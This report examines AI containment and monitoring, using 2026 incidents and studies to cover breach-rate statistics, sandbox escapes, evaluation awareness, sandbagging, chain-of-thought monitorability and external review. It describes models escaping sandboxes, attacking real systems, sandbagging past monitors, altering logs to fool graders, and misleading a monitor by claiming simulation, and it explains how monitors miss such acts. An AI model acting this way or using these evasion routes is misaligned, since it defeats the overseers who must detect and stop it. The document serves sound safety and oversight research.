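Many safety tests end without a breach. If n independent runs are all clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on the breach rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or about 3/n.

If a model has no breaches in 300 independent runs, its true breach rate could still be as high as about 1%. A developer that then starts 100,000 runs could have 1,000 breaches. It would need about 30,000 clean test runs to lower that possible total to 10. Even if Mythos 5.1's zero came from 150 runs, as the hacking results did, a rate of 2% would still be possible in that scenario.

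A developer comparing two generations also wants to know whether the breach rate has risen, which small tests often fail to show. Suppose the true rate rises from 1% to 3%, and the team tests each model 100 times. The older model would have at most one breach about 74% of the time, and the newer one still would about 19% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a standard statistical test, the team would need roughly 770 runs of each model.

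Detecting a small difference between two low rates takes a very large number of scenarios. Distinguishing Opus 5.5's 3.3% from Mythos 5.2's 3.1% would take around 120,000 per model, so for practical purposes the two models scored the same.

All of this assumes independent runs, and repeated runs of the same scenario usually aren't. If a model ignores the way out in one attempt, it will probably ignore it in the next. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of runs:

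n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 300 clean runs were 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, with a ρ of 0.5, they would count as only about 55 independent runs, and a breach rate of about 5% would still be possible. Writing 30 new scenarios would help much more than 300 more runs of the old ones.

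Averages can also hide a single bad scenario. If a tester ran 25 scenarios 40 times each and saw eight breaches, the overall breach rate would be 0.8%. But if all eight came from one scenario, the rate in that scenario would be 20%. If the developer's own work resembles that scenario, the average would badly understate the breach rate to expect.

Unclear test results can make a training mistake hard to recognise, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with and one without some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done. In tests at the time, the version without the exercises behaved slightly worse, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic usually saw between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake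 that likely contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour.

Anthropic later tested specifically for a habit of explaining away evidence that an action is wrong. It ran 12 scenarios designed to provoke the habit and graded the results from 1 to 10 (worst). The released model averaged about 4.1, and a version that had trained on more of the exercises averaged about 2.8. More runs of the original tests might not have revealed the difference, because those tests didn't target this habit. But when a result is too small to interpret and suggests a problem, a developer should at least investigate before choosing the more convenient version.

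### Whether newer models restore a margin

Some of these results suggest that better-behaved models can restore safety that was lost as models became more capable. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, misuse of things outside the weakened sandbox fell from 39% to 3.1%, and severely harmful acts in the replicated hacking exercise fell from 82% to about a third. Anthropic thinks part of the reason is that it removed many training environments that rewarded cheating and added more that reward a model for stopping.

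The result depends on which older model is used for comparison, though. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an outlier, and almost any successor would have looked good beside it. Compared with the models of early 2026, the record is mixed. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 committed harmful acts in 31–33% of runs, up from 21–22% for the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. With 150 runs of each model, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. However, the new models were much better at staying inside the sandbox during ordinary coding work.

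The three OpenAI models in AISI's series cheated at about the same rate, so they don't show a trend towards restraint either. Restraint seems to depend on how a developer trains a model, and the two versions of Mythos 5 show that one decision about usability can reduce it.

A containment margin depends on what the model can do, so it doesn't widen when a model is less inclined to look for a way out. Anthropic warns that more capable models are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

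Restraint reduces the expected number of escapes. If the drop from 39% to 3.1% carried over to real work, the model would try about one-thirteenth as often, and its chance of success per attempt would have to rise about thirteenfold to cancel the benefit. A rise that large is possible because success rates against a strong sandbox start out very low. For example, a model that learned to combine minor flaws could go from a 0.1% chance of success to 5%, a fiftyfold increase.

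Developers can also lower the rate at which a model reaches outside its sandbox without replacing the model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at deployment reduced this rate by up to 96%. They tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. At best, a model that reached outside a third of the time would do so about 1.3% of the time with these measures. They take little effort and are well worth using, but they complicate comparisons between models. If the new model gets better instructions than the old one did, the instructions may explain most of the improvement.

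On this evidence, some newer models have regained part of the restraint that Mythos 5 lacked, but nobody has shown that sandboxes have regained their safety margin against these models. A register should therefore record a model's inclination to escape separately from the sandbox's margin. A better inclination score can lower the number of escapes expected this quarter, but it shouldn't delay the next sandbox test, because the timing of that test depends on what the model could do if it tried.

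Another reason for caution is that models may behave better when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's hacking replication, however, models did serious harm only when they had said that the situation was in some way fake, which it was. Their behaviour in a real system could therefore be better or worse than the scores suggest.

### Tests built from real failures

OpenAI and Anthropic both now turn failures into tests for later models. OpenAI began doing this after its long-running model worked around its restrictions. The company paused access, wrote adversarial tests based on what it had seen, and trained the model to do better. One cause was that the model remembered instructions less well during long runs. OpenAI reports that better scores on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is evidence that most benchmarks lack.

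OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, without good reason, the model logged in to other machines assigned to its own user and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, it tried to stop every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out. The second case seems low in severity partly because of luck, so a review of a control should consider what an action could have done as well as what it did.

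Replays also vary because, as OpenAI notes, the model won't necessarily try the same thing again. One clean replay is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard works. If the model repeats its misbehaviour only a third of the time, five replays would all be clean about 13% of the time even without the new safeguard.

Anthropic has made its three replicated scenarios a standard part of pre-release testing. It had never before tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. It plans to add runs that last thousands of turns, more impossible tasks and groups of agents working together.

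All these tests are limited to what has already happened. In its account, published on July 20, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. The week before publication, agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had learned from one persistent model working alone, but the next failure came from hundreds of agents sharing a message board. OpenAI warned in the same article that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

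If a developer trains a model on its incident tests, they stop being a reliable measure, because a good score may show only that the model has memorized the scenarios. Developers should keep part of each test set out of training and change some of the details in that part, such as the kind of work or the type of barrier.

Developers can turn near misses into tests before anyone gets hurt. In one of AISI's evaluations, a faulty setup had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, though AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system. Any developer could build a test based on this incident without waiting for a near miss of its own.

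A team can use the same method to test assumptions that have never failed. One assumption in the sample register was that a model doesn't know where the gaps in its monitor's coverage are. To test it, a team could leave a false description of a gap in a shared folder, give each new model an ordinary task that involves reading the folder, and see whether any model tries to use the gap.

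## Checking that the tests and monitors still work

A developer that re-tests its sandbox on every new model assumes that the model behaves during the test as it would in ordinary work and tries as hard as it can. Many of the monitors that watch the model afterwards depend on the assumption that its written reasoning shows what it is doing and why. The gains in ability that weaken a sandbox can also make these containment assumptions false.

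It is harder to notice that a test or monitor has stopped working than that a sandbox has. An escape may crash a server or prompt a complaint from outside, but a broken monitor produces no alerts, just like a working monitor when nothing is wrong. A test that no longer works can also make a containment margin look wider than it is. If a model hides a skill during the test, the security team enters the low score in its register and schedules the next review too late.

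UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* and expected oversight to erode unless somebody intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had tests of new models before release, and reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

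### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. The highest rate so far is from a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

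Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, found lower rates in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo has no rate for Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it couldn't read Sol's reasoning.

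Anthropic uses a stricter measure by asking whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. An investigator reviews each transcript from Anthropic's behavioural audits, using tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge then decides whether this happened. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models.

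| Model | Share of runs | What the testers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | 96% | The model considers whether it is under evaluation |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% | The model voices awareness in Apollo's deception tests |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | The same |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | The model voices awareness in simulated coding work |
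| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% | The same |

The table can't show whether Mythos 5.2 is more suspicious than Astra, because the tasks and definitions differ. Comparisons within a single test are more useful, and in each of them the newer model is more suspicious.

If a model says in its reasoning that it might be in a test, that shows only that the possibility occurred to it. It may have dismissed the idea a line later, or behaved as it would have anyway. The absence of such a remark doesn't show much either. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's tools detected Mythos recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any trace in its reasoning.

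In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, two of the models attacked real systems while reasoning that the systems were simulated. The usual worry is the reverse, that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. A developer that dismissed every bad test result because "the model knew it was a test" would have ignored the best available warning of this behavior.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which AISI carried out after its own incident, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, although it leaves open how much weight the evidence deserves. When AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises, the model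 took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced the model's actions.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing, and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 40% of test runs, testers will measure a rate of 6.8%. If its successor behaves identically but is suspicious in 96% of runs, they will measure 2.3%. The score has improved by two-thirds, while the rate in real work, where the model has no reason for suspicion, is still 10%. (These rates are invented, apart from the 96%.)

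One way to check for this is to exclude the runs in which a model voiced suspicion and compare the rest. OpenAI did this with 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to models. It replayed the final step of each task with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol, using another model to simulate the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. In the tasks where neither model voiced suspicion, the reduction was about 57%, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unvoiced suspicion still could.

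This check stops working as models become more suspicious. If a model were suspicious in 96% of runs, only 4% would be left to compare, and those would probably be unusual.

Researchers can also suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, describes how the company inhibited patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated more with harmful requests, but its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with these patterns inhibited, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without inhibition. The increased cooperation suggests that some of Mythos Preview's refusals depended on suspecting a test, though the inhibition may also have affected the model in other ways.

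A third approach is to change the evidence the model sees, as Anthropic did when it replayed the Mythos 5 incident. Each method misses different problems, so a developer should use more than one.

cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 doesn't estimate how suspicion changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The complaint is fair. The 43% tells a reader how often awareness shaped a choice, but a security team needs to know whether the choices got better or worse, and by how much.

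Without such an estimate, low rates of misbehaviour mean little. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model so often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it.

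### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, matters for containment because developers choose sandboxes and other controls based partly on what a model has failed to do.

In *LLMs Can Covertly Sandbag on Capability Evaluations Against Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) told models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities and to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning. When the models knew about the monitor and succeeded in underperforming, they got past it 16–36% of the time.

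*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (AISI, 2025) describes a harder test. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Methods that looked only at the models' answers failed because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model convincingly. Methods that read the models' internal activity were more promising but raised false alarms. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

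These studies used older models. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, seemed able to do so without setting off monitors built to catch sandbagging. In all of this work, researchers told or trained the models to sandbag, so it doesn't show that models do so on their own initiative. It does show that a clean result may only mean that the detector missed the sandbagging.

A clean result is weaker evidence when the test or monitor misses more cases. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and its monitor misses 36% of cases and never raises a false alarm. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. If the monitor instead misses 90% of cases, the chance falls only to about 9%.

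No single test can show that sandbagging is absent, but a combination of results would be fairly good evidence:

- The detection method catches versions of this same model that the developer has deliberately trained to sandbag. Catching older, less capable sandbaggers isn't enough.
- Training on correct examples raises the model's score no more than it raises the score of a comparison model known to be trying.
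- The model does about as well on dangerous tasks as on harmless ones that need the same skills. A model that repairs difficult software faults but can't find a simple security flaw needs an explanation.

Even the training result could mislead if a model can hold back during training. *Exploration Hacking* examines this problem. Apollo Research (2026) points out that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging. A developer can't show that its methods do this without measuring how often its detector misses sandbagging.

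According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, much of the evidence about sandbagging and about models' suspicion that they are being tested comes from reading the models' reasoning. If written reasoning stops being informative, a developer loses several of its checks at once.

### Why written reasoning is useful, and when it isn't

Developers now commonly have one AI model review another's actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before acting. Reading this reasoning can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. It can also distinguish sabotage from an honest mistake, which may look identical in a record of actions. This kind of monitoring depends on three assumptions, all of which weakened in 2026: that the model needs written reasoning to do the harmful task, that the reasoning it writes is what actually guides it, and that the monitor understands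 that reasoning correctly.

Models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. In AISI tests reported by 凤凰网, Astra wrote no working and solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take the student about six minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning may have nothing to read if the harmful step is short enough for the model to work out without writing.

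Models have also become better at controlling what they write. When AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent ones did better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it escape notice. But it found no sign that Astra can hide a complicated plan inside innocent-looking text. For now, the danger is probably greatest in tasks that need little reasoning.

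Watching actions alone isn't a full substitute. In another AISI experiment, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor read only their actions. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without an alert 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

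A developer can damage this source of evidence by accident. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to write what scores well and hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this, but found in spring 2026 that a fraction of its training runs had rewarded or penalised the chain of thought. It traced the error to several misconfigurations, and added technical measures to prevent a repeat when it rebuilt its training environments that spring. A monitor trusted because it worked on an earlier model could have become less effective during those runs, even though the monitor itself had not changed.

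Keeping such mistakes out of training may not be enough. Astra's control over its reasoning increased markedly during reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that nothing in training directly graded the reasoning to any significant extent. The company is still looking for the cause. It says that if later models become harder to monitor in the same way, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

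### The monitor that believed Mythos 5

A model's written reasoning can mislead the monitor that reads it. Anthropic ran its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the records of its 2026 incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as a reason to permit its actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

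Monitoring should still include the model's reasoning. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor raised an alarm only because the reasoning described the harm the model had caused. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged nothing. Either version of the monitor alone would have missed one of the two incidents. Running both versions and investigating an alert from either would have caught both incidents, but with more false alarms. If each version wrongly flags 1% of ordinary actions, the pair will wrongly flag up to 2%.

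The live blocking monitors that Anthropic added after its July discoveries reliably caught the behaviour in these records. The comparison somewhat favours them, because Anthropic tested them on the same incidents that prompted their creation. They also have the narrower task of checking whether a model is trying to get out of its test environment, which depends less on the model's opinion about whether anyone would be harmed.

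### When the overseer falls behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and give each side an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. The overseer's chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O) / 400))

O is the overseer's score at catching the system, and S is the system's score at getting past the overseer. If the scores are equal, the overseer has a 50% chance of catching the system. If the system is 400 points ahead, that chance falls to about 9%. Each score rises with general ability only within a certain range. Below that range a model can't play the game at all, and above it more ability no longer helps.

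Suppose a monitor catches 90% of one model's attempts, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points. If the next model gains 200 points and the monitor stays the same, it will catch 74%. After another 200 points, it will catch 47%. The first gain lowers the catch rate by 16 percentage points and the second by 27, so a developer that has seen a small decline shouldn't expect the next one to be equally small.

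The researchers also considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees the next. They calculate that with the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 10.0% in a game of finding flaws deliberately hidden in code. The code game is closer to what a monitor of software agents has to do.

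These results come from simplified games with models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't transfer to a real monitor. A developer can also give its monitor advantages that the games lack, such as network logs. The results are still useful because they show that a monitor's performance depends on the capability gap between it and the agents it watches, so it can get worse every time the company upgrades the agents but not the monitor.

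Upgrading the monitor to the newest model brings a different risk. If the agent and its monitor share the same training, they may find the same bad argument persuasive. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) observes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and calls for outsiders to test whether these monitors can be trusted.

### Practical checks

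The most direct way to check a monitor is to plant failures and count how many it catches. OpenAI does this with synthetic cases. Its monitor's most serious category, misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan, has only been triggered by these cases and by false alarms. Without the synthetic cases, OpenAI could not tell whether the monitor can detect such misbehaviour.

By the arithmetic for clean runs, a monitor that catches all 60 of 60 varied, independent planted cases could still miss about 5% of such cases in general. The cases also have to be difficult in the right way. A set in which the model openly admits its misbehavior would not have exposed the weakness in Anthropic's offline monitor, so some cases should include a confident, wrong explanation of why the action is harmless. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, which any developer can use as a first case.

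Each new model needs new cases, because a monitor that catches the previous model's attempts may miss its successor's. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that such measurements could help determine how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind. In the sample register, the row for the transcript monitor could record the catch rate with and without the reasoning, and the hardest problem the model can solve without writing anything down.

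Developers can also question the agent. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by OpenAI researchers, found that asking a model follow-up questions, and giving the monitor its reasoning about them, makes misbehaviour easier to detect. The wording of the questions affects the answers. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to enter the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, it conceded every time that the permission did not. Mythos 5's answers were less reliable, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them.

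The developer can check a test by comparing it with real use. OpenAI gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from real work and one from its simulation of Astra, and asked which was real. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. The developer should also compare how often the model says it suspects it is being tested, and how often it misbehaves, in tests and in real work. If misbehaviour is much more common in real work, the test no longer predicts anything useful, whatever the reason.

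A working monitor doesn't help if reviewers dismiss its correct warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Each month, a second reviewer could recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts, along with the first reviewer's decisions on a few planted failures. If the first reviewer dismissed the planted failures too, the problem is in the review, and a better monitor won't fix it.

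## Watching between reviews, outside checks and the decision to stop

Even a reliable monitor catches misbehaviour only in the runs it covers. Between formal reviews, a developer also needs people who read the alerts and have the authority to stop a run.

### How much the monitors cover

Anthropic began using its classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. For those eleven months, the classifiers' test results, however good, did not apply to these chats.

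The share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches is its coverage multiplied by its catch rate. A monitor that covers 80% of agent runs and catches 90% of the misbehaviour in them catches 72% overall. Improving the catch rate to 99% would raise this to 79%, while covering every run instead would raise it to 90%. These figures assume that misbehaviour is spread evenly across runs, which it wasn't in 2026, when most of the known incidents happened in lightly monitored evaluations. If half the misbehaviour happens in the 20% of runs that nobody monitors, the original monitor catches only 45%.

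Monitoring coverage is hard to measure. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that began inside OpenAI on July 21. Rein, of METR, and Kaufman, of Redwood Research, tried to estimate how much of the company's agent use its misalignment monitoring covered, and whether agents could disable or subvert it. They had access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's prompts, interviewed about a dozen staff, and wrote a 61-page internal report that included several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. The exercise examined the system as it stood on July 21, so it doesn't establish how much OpenAI's expanded monitoring covers now.

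The records also need protection from the agents. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that developers should treat their logging and monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. Current models still seem bad at hiding what they did. But OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and logs to fool automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, though a successful attempt would be harder to observe.

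### OpenAI's monitoring system

In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

In the system's first stage, small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The classifiers need little enough computing power to allow wide coverage, but the investigators never receive what the classifiers miss. If each of two stages catches 95% of the misbehaviour that reaches it, together they catch about 90%. The first stage may also need retraining for each new model, as other probes generally do, so it should have its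 own row in the containment register.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

Monitoring a model's inference (running it, as opposed to training it) adds roughly 20% to the compute that inference uses. If a company monitors 30% of its inference, its total inference compute rises by about 6%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face incident at $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time, delayed research and the harm to Hugging Face. Still, a manager looking for savings can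 see the monitoring bill every month but may never learn of the incidents that monitoring prevented.

OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since the company now knows what to look for. The pause rule may be the more important improvement. On-call staff already had a correct alert when they let the run continue on June 27, and the new rule would have required them to prove it false first.

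### Testing boundaries every day

According to OpenAI's technical report, security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. A sandbox that passes its test on Monday may therefore have a way out by Thursday, even though nobody has changed the sandbox itself.

If a gap opens at a random time and the team checks at regular intervals, the gap stays open for half the interval on average. That is about six weeks with a check every 90 days and 12 hours with a daily check. The open connection in Anthropic's outside test environments lasted at least six months.

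OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack these boundaries continuously. It is also adding decoys to its research systems. A decoy might be a fake password that no legitimate run would need, so any attempt to use it should trigger an alert.

Anthropic asks outside partners to run a similar test before each hacking evaluation. The model under test first looks for flaws in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test runs under close human supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. Using the model about to be evaluated is sensible, since an older model might miss a flaw that the new one can find. Partners should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because agents tend to look for other routes when it can't.

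### Counting near misses

In a near miss, a containment assumption fails or comes under pressure, but nobody outside is harmed. Examples include a blocked escape attempt and a misconfiguration that a model used without compromising an outside system. Anthropic found several misconfigurations of this kind when it searched its recent evaluations.

Raw counts are misleading when the amount of work changes. Suppose a developer records four near misses in 20,000 runs in June and 12 in 30,000 runs in July. The count has tripled, but the rate has only doubled. Even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, there would be about a 17% chance of at least 12 of the 16 near misses falling in July. Better monitoring would also raise the count. Waiting for a statistically convincing trend could take months.

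Tracking incidents by severity can reveal a problem sooner than tracking only their overall rate. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, had risen sharply.

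Some near misses should trigger a review immediately, whatever the count, because a single case can disprove an assumption in the register.

### Anthropic's training environments

A rising workload can be a sign of trouble before any incident occurs. Anthropic trains models with reinforcement learning in many environments, each with tasks and a way of scoring them. Some environments have faults that allow reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to do this until late in training. It then built tools to look for such habits, which grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

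By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and staff could not filter or fix the faults as fast as they arrived.

Suppose a company creates 1,000 environments a week and its software flags 10% of them for review. At two hours each, those 100 reviews take 200 hours. Four reviewers working 35 hours each can finish 70, so the backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 390 after 13 weeks. The company can hire more reviewers, slow production or spend less time on each decision. The last option is the easiest, but it clears the backlog without making the environments any safer.

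Anthropic slowed production. During a month-long freeze in April, it flagged over 10% of the environments and had time to rebuild the underlying software. The teams that owned the environments used the freeze to test and repair them, and each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return to training. Environments and rewards now have to follow an agreed specification.

The freeze began about three months before Anthropic discovered its first incidents, but the company suspects that remaining faults contributed to them. Some faults got through because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings, and Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

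A security team could track a similar strain in its own work by recording the age of the oldest unreviewed alert, the time spent on each review and the share of alerts dismissed. A sudden rise in dismissals might mean the detector has got worse or the reviewers are overloaded.

### Who can stop a run

Rein cites an OpenAI incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. Faster detection could have ended the run at most 18 minutes sooner.

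The delay was longer on July 19. The alert that eventually exposed the Hugging Face intrusion arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. At about 14:43, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage. A pause at 12:33, half an hour after the alert, would probably have prevented this.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. That process may work for deciding whether to release a model, but it is too slow for an overnight alert. OpenAI is now specifying which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. It is also developing software that would end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond.

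OpenAI instead designed the monitor for its long-running model to pause a session and alert the user, who can continue if it was a false alarm. This is convenient for minor alerts, but it leaves the decision to the person who most wants the result. When an alert concerns a security boundary, someone outside the project should decide whether to continue.

Staff also need to find everything they want to stop. On July 23, OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of models behind the intrusion. Six days later, the company found and shut down another, little-used version. OpenAI is developing tools to halt every run of a given model or evaluation at once.

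### What outside reviewers found

Companies find it hard to judge their own projects, so several now let outsiders check their work. Anthropic's August risk report, which covers models up to July 15, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

METR responded on October 20 with Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

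This is an inability argument, so it won't hold for long. The review appeared 97 days after July 15, and by then Anthropic had also released Mythos 5.1. At METR's doubling time of about 129 days, the length of tasks that the best models can complete would have grown by about 70% over those 97 days. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4, a much weaker model. Reviewers can keep using this argument for new models only until one is capable enough to make it false.

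The doubt about Anthropic's methods makes the problem worse. If the company applies the same methods to its next model and again rates the risk as low, the risk may be low, or the methods may have missed an increase. No one could find out which by repeating the assessment. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report the possibility that its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

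An accurate outside check can also become outdated. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. OpenAI's agents left their first known file on the package server five weeks later.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review, though it removed nothing. Since October 15, however, Anthropic has given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

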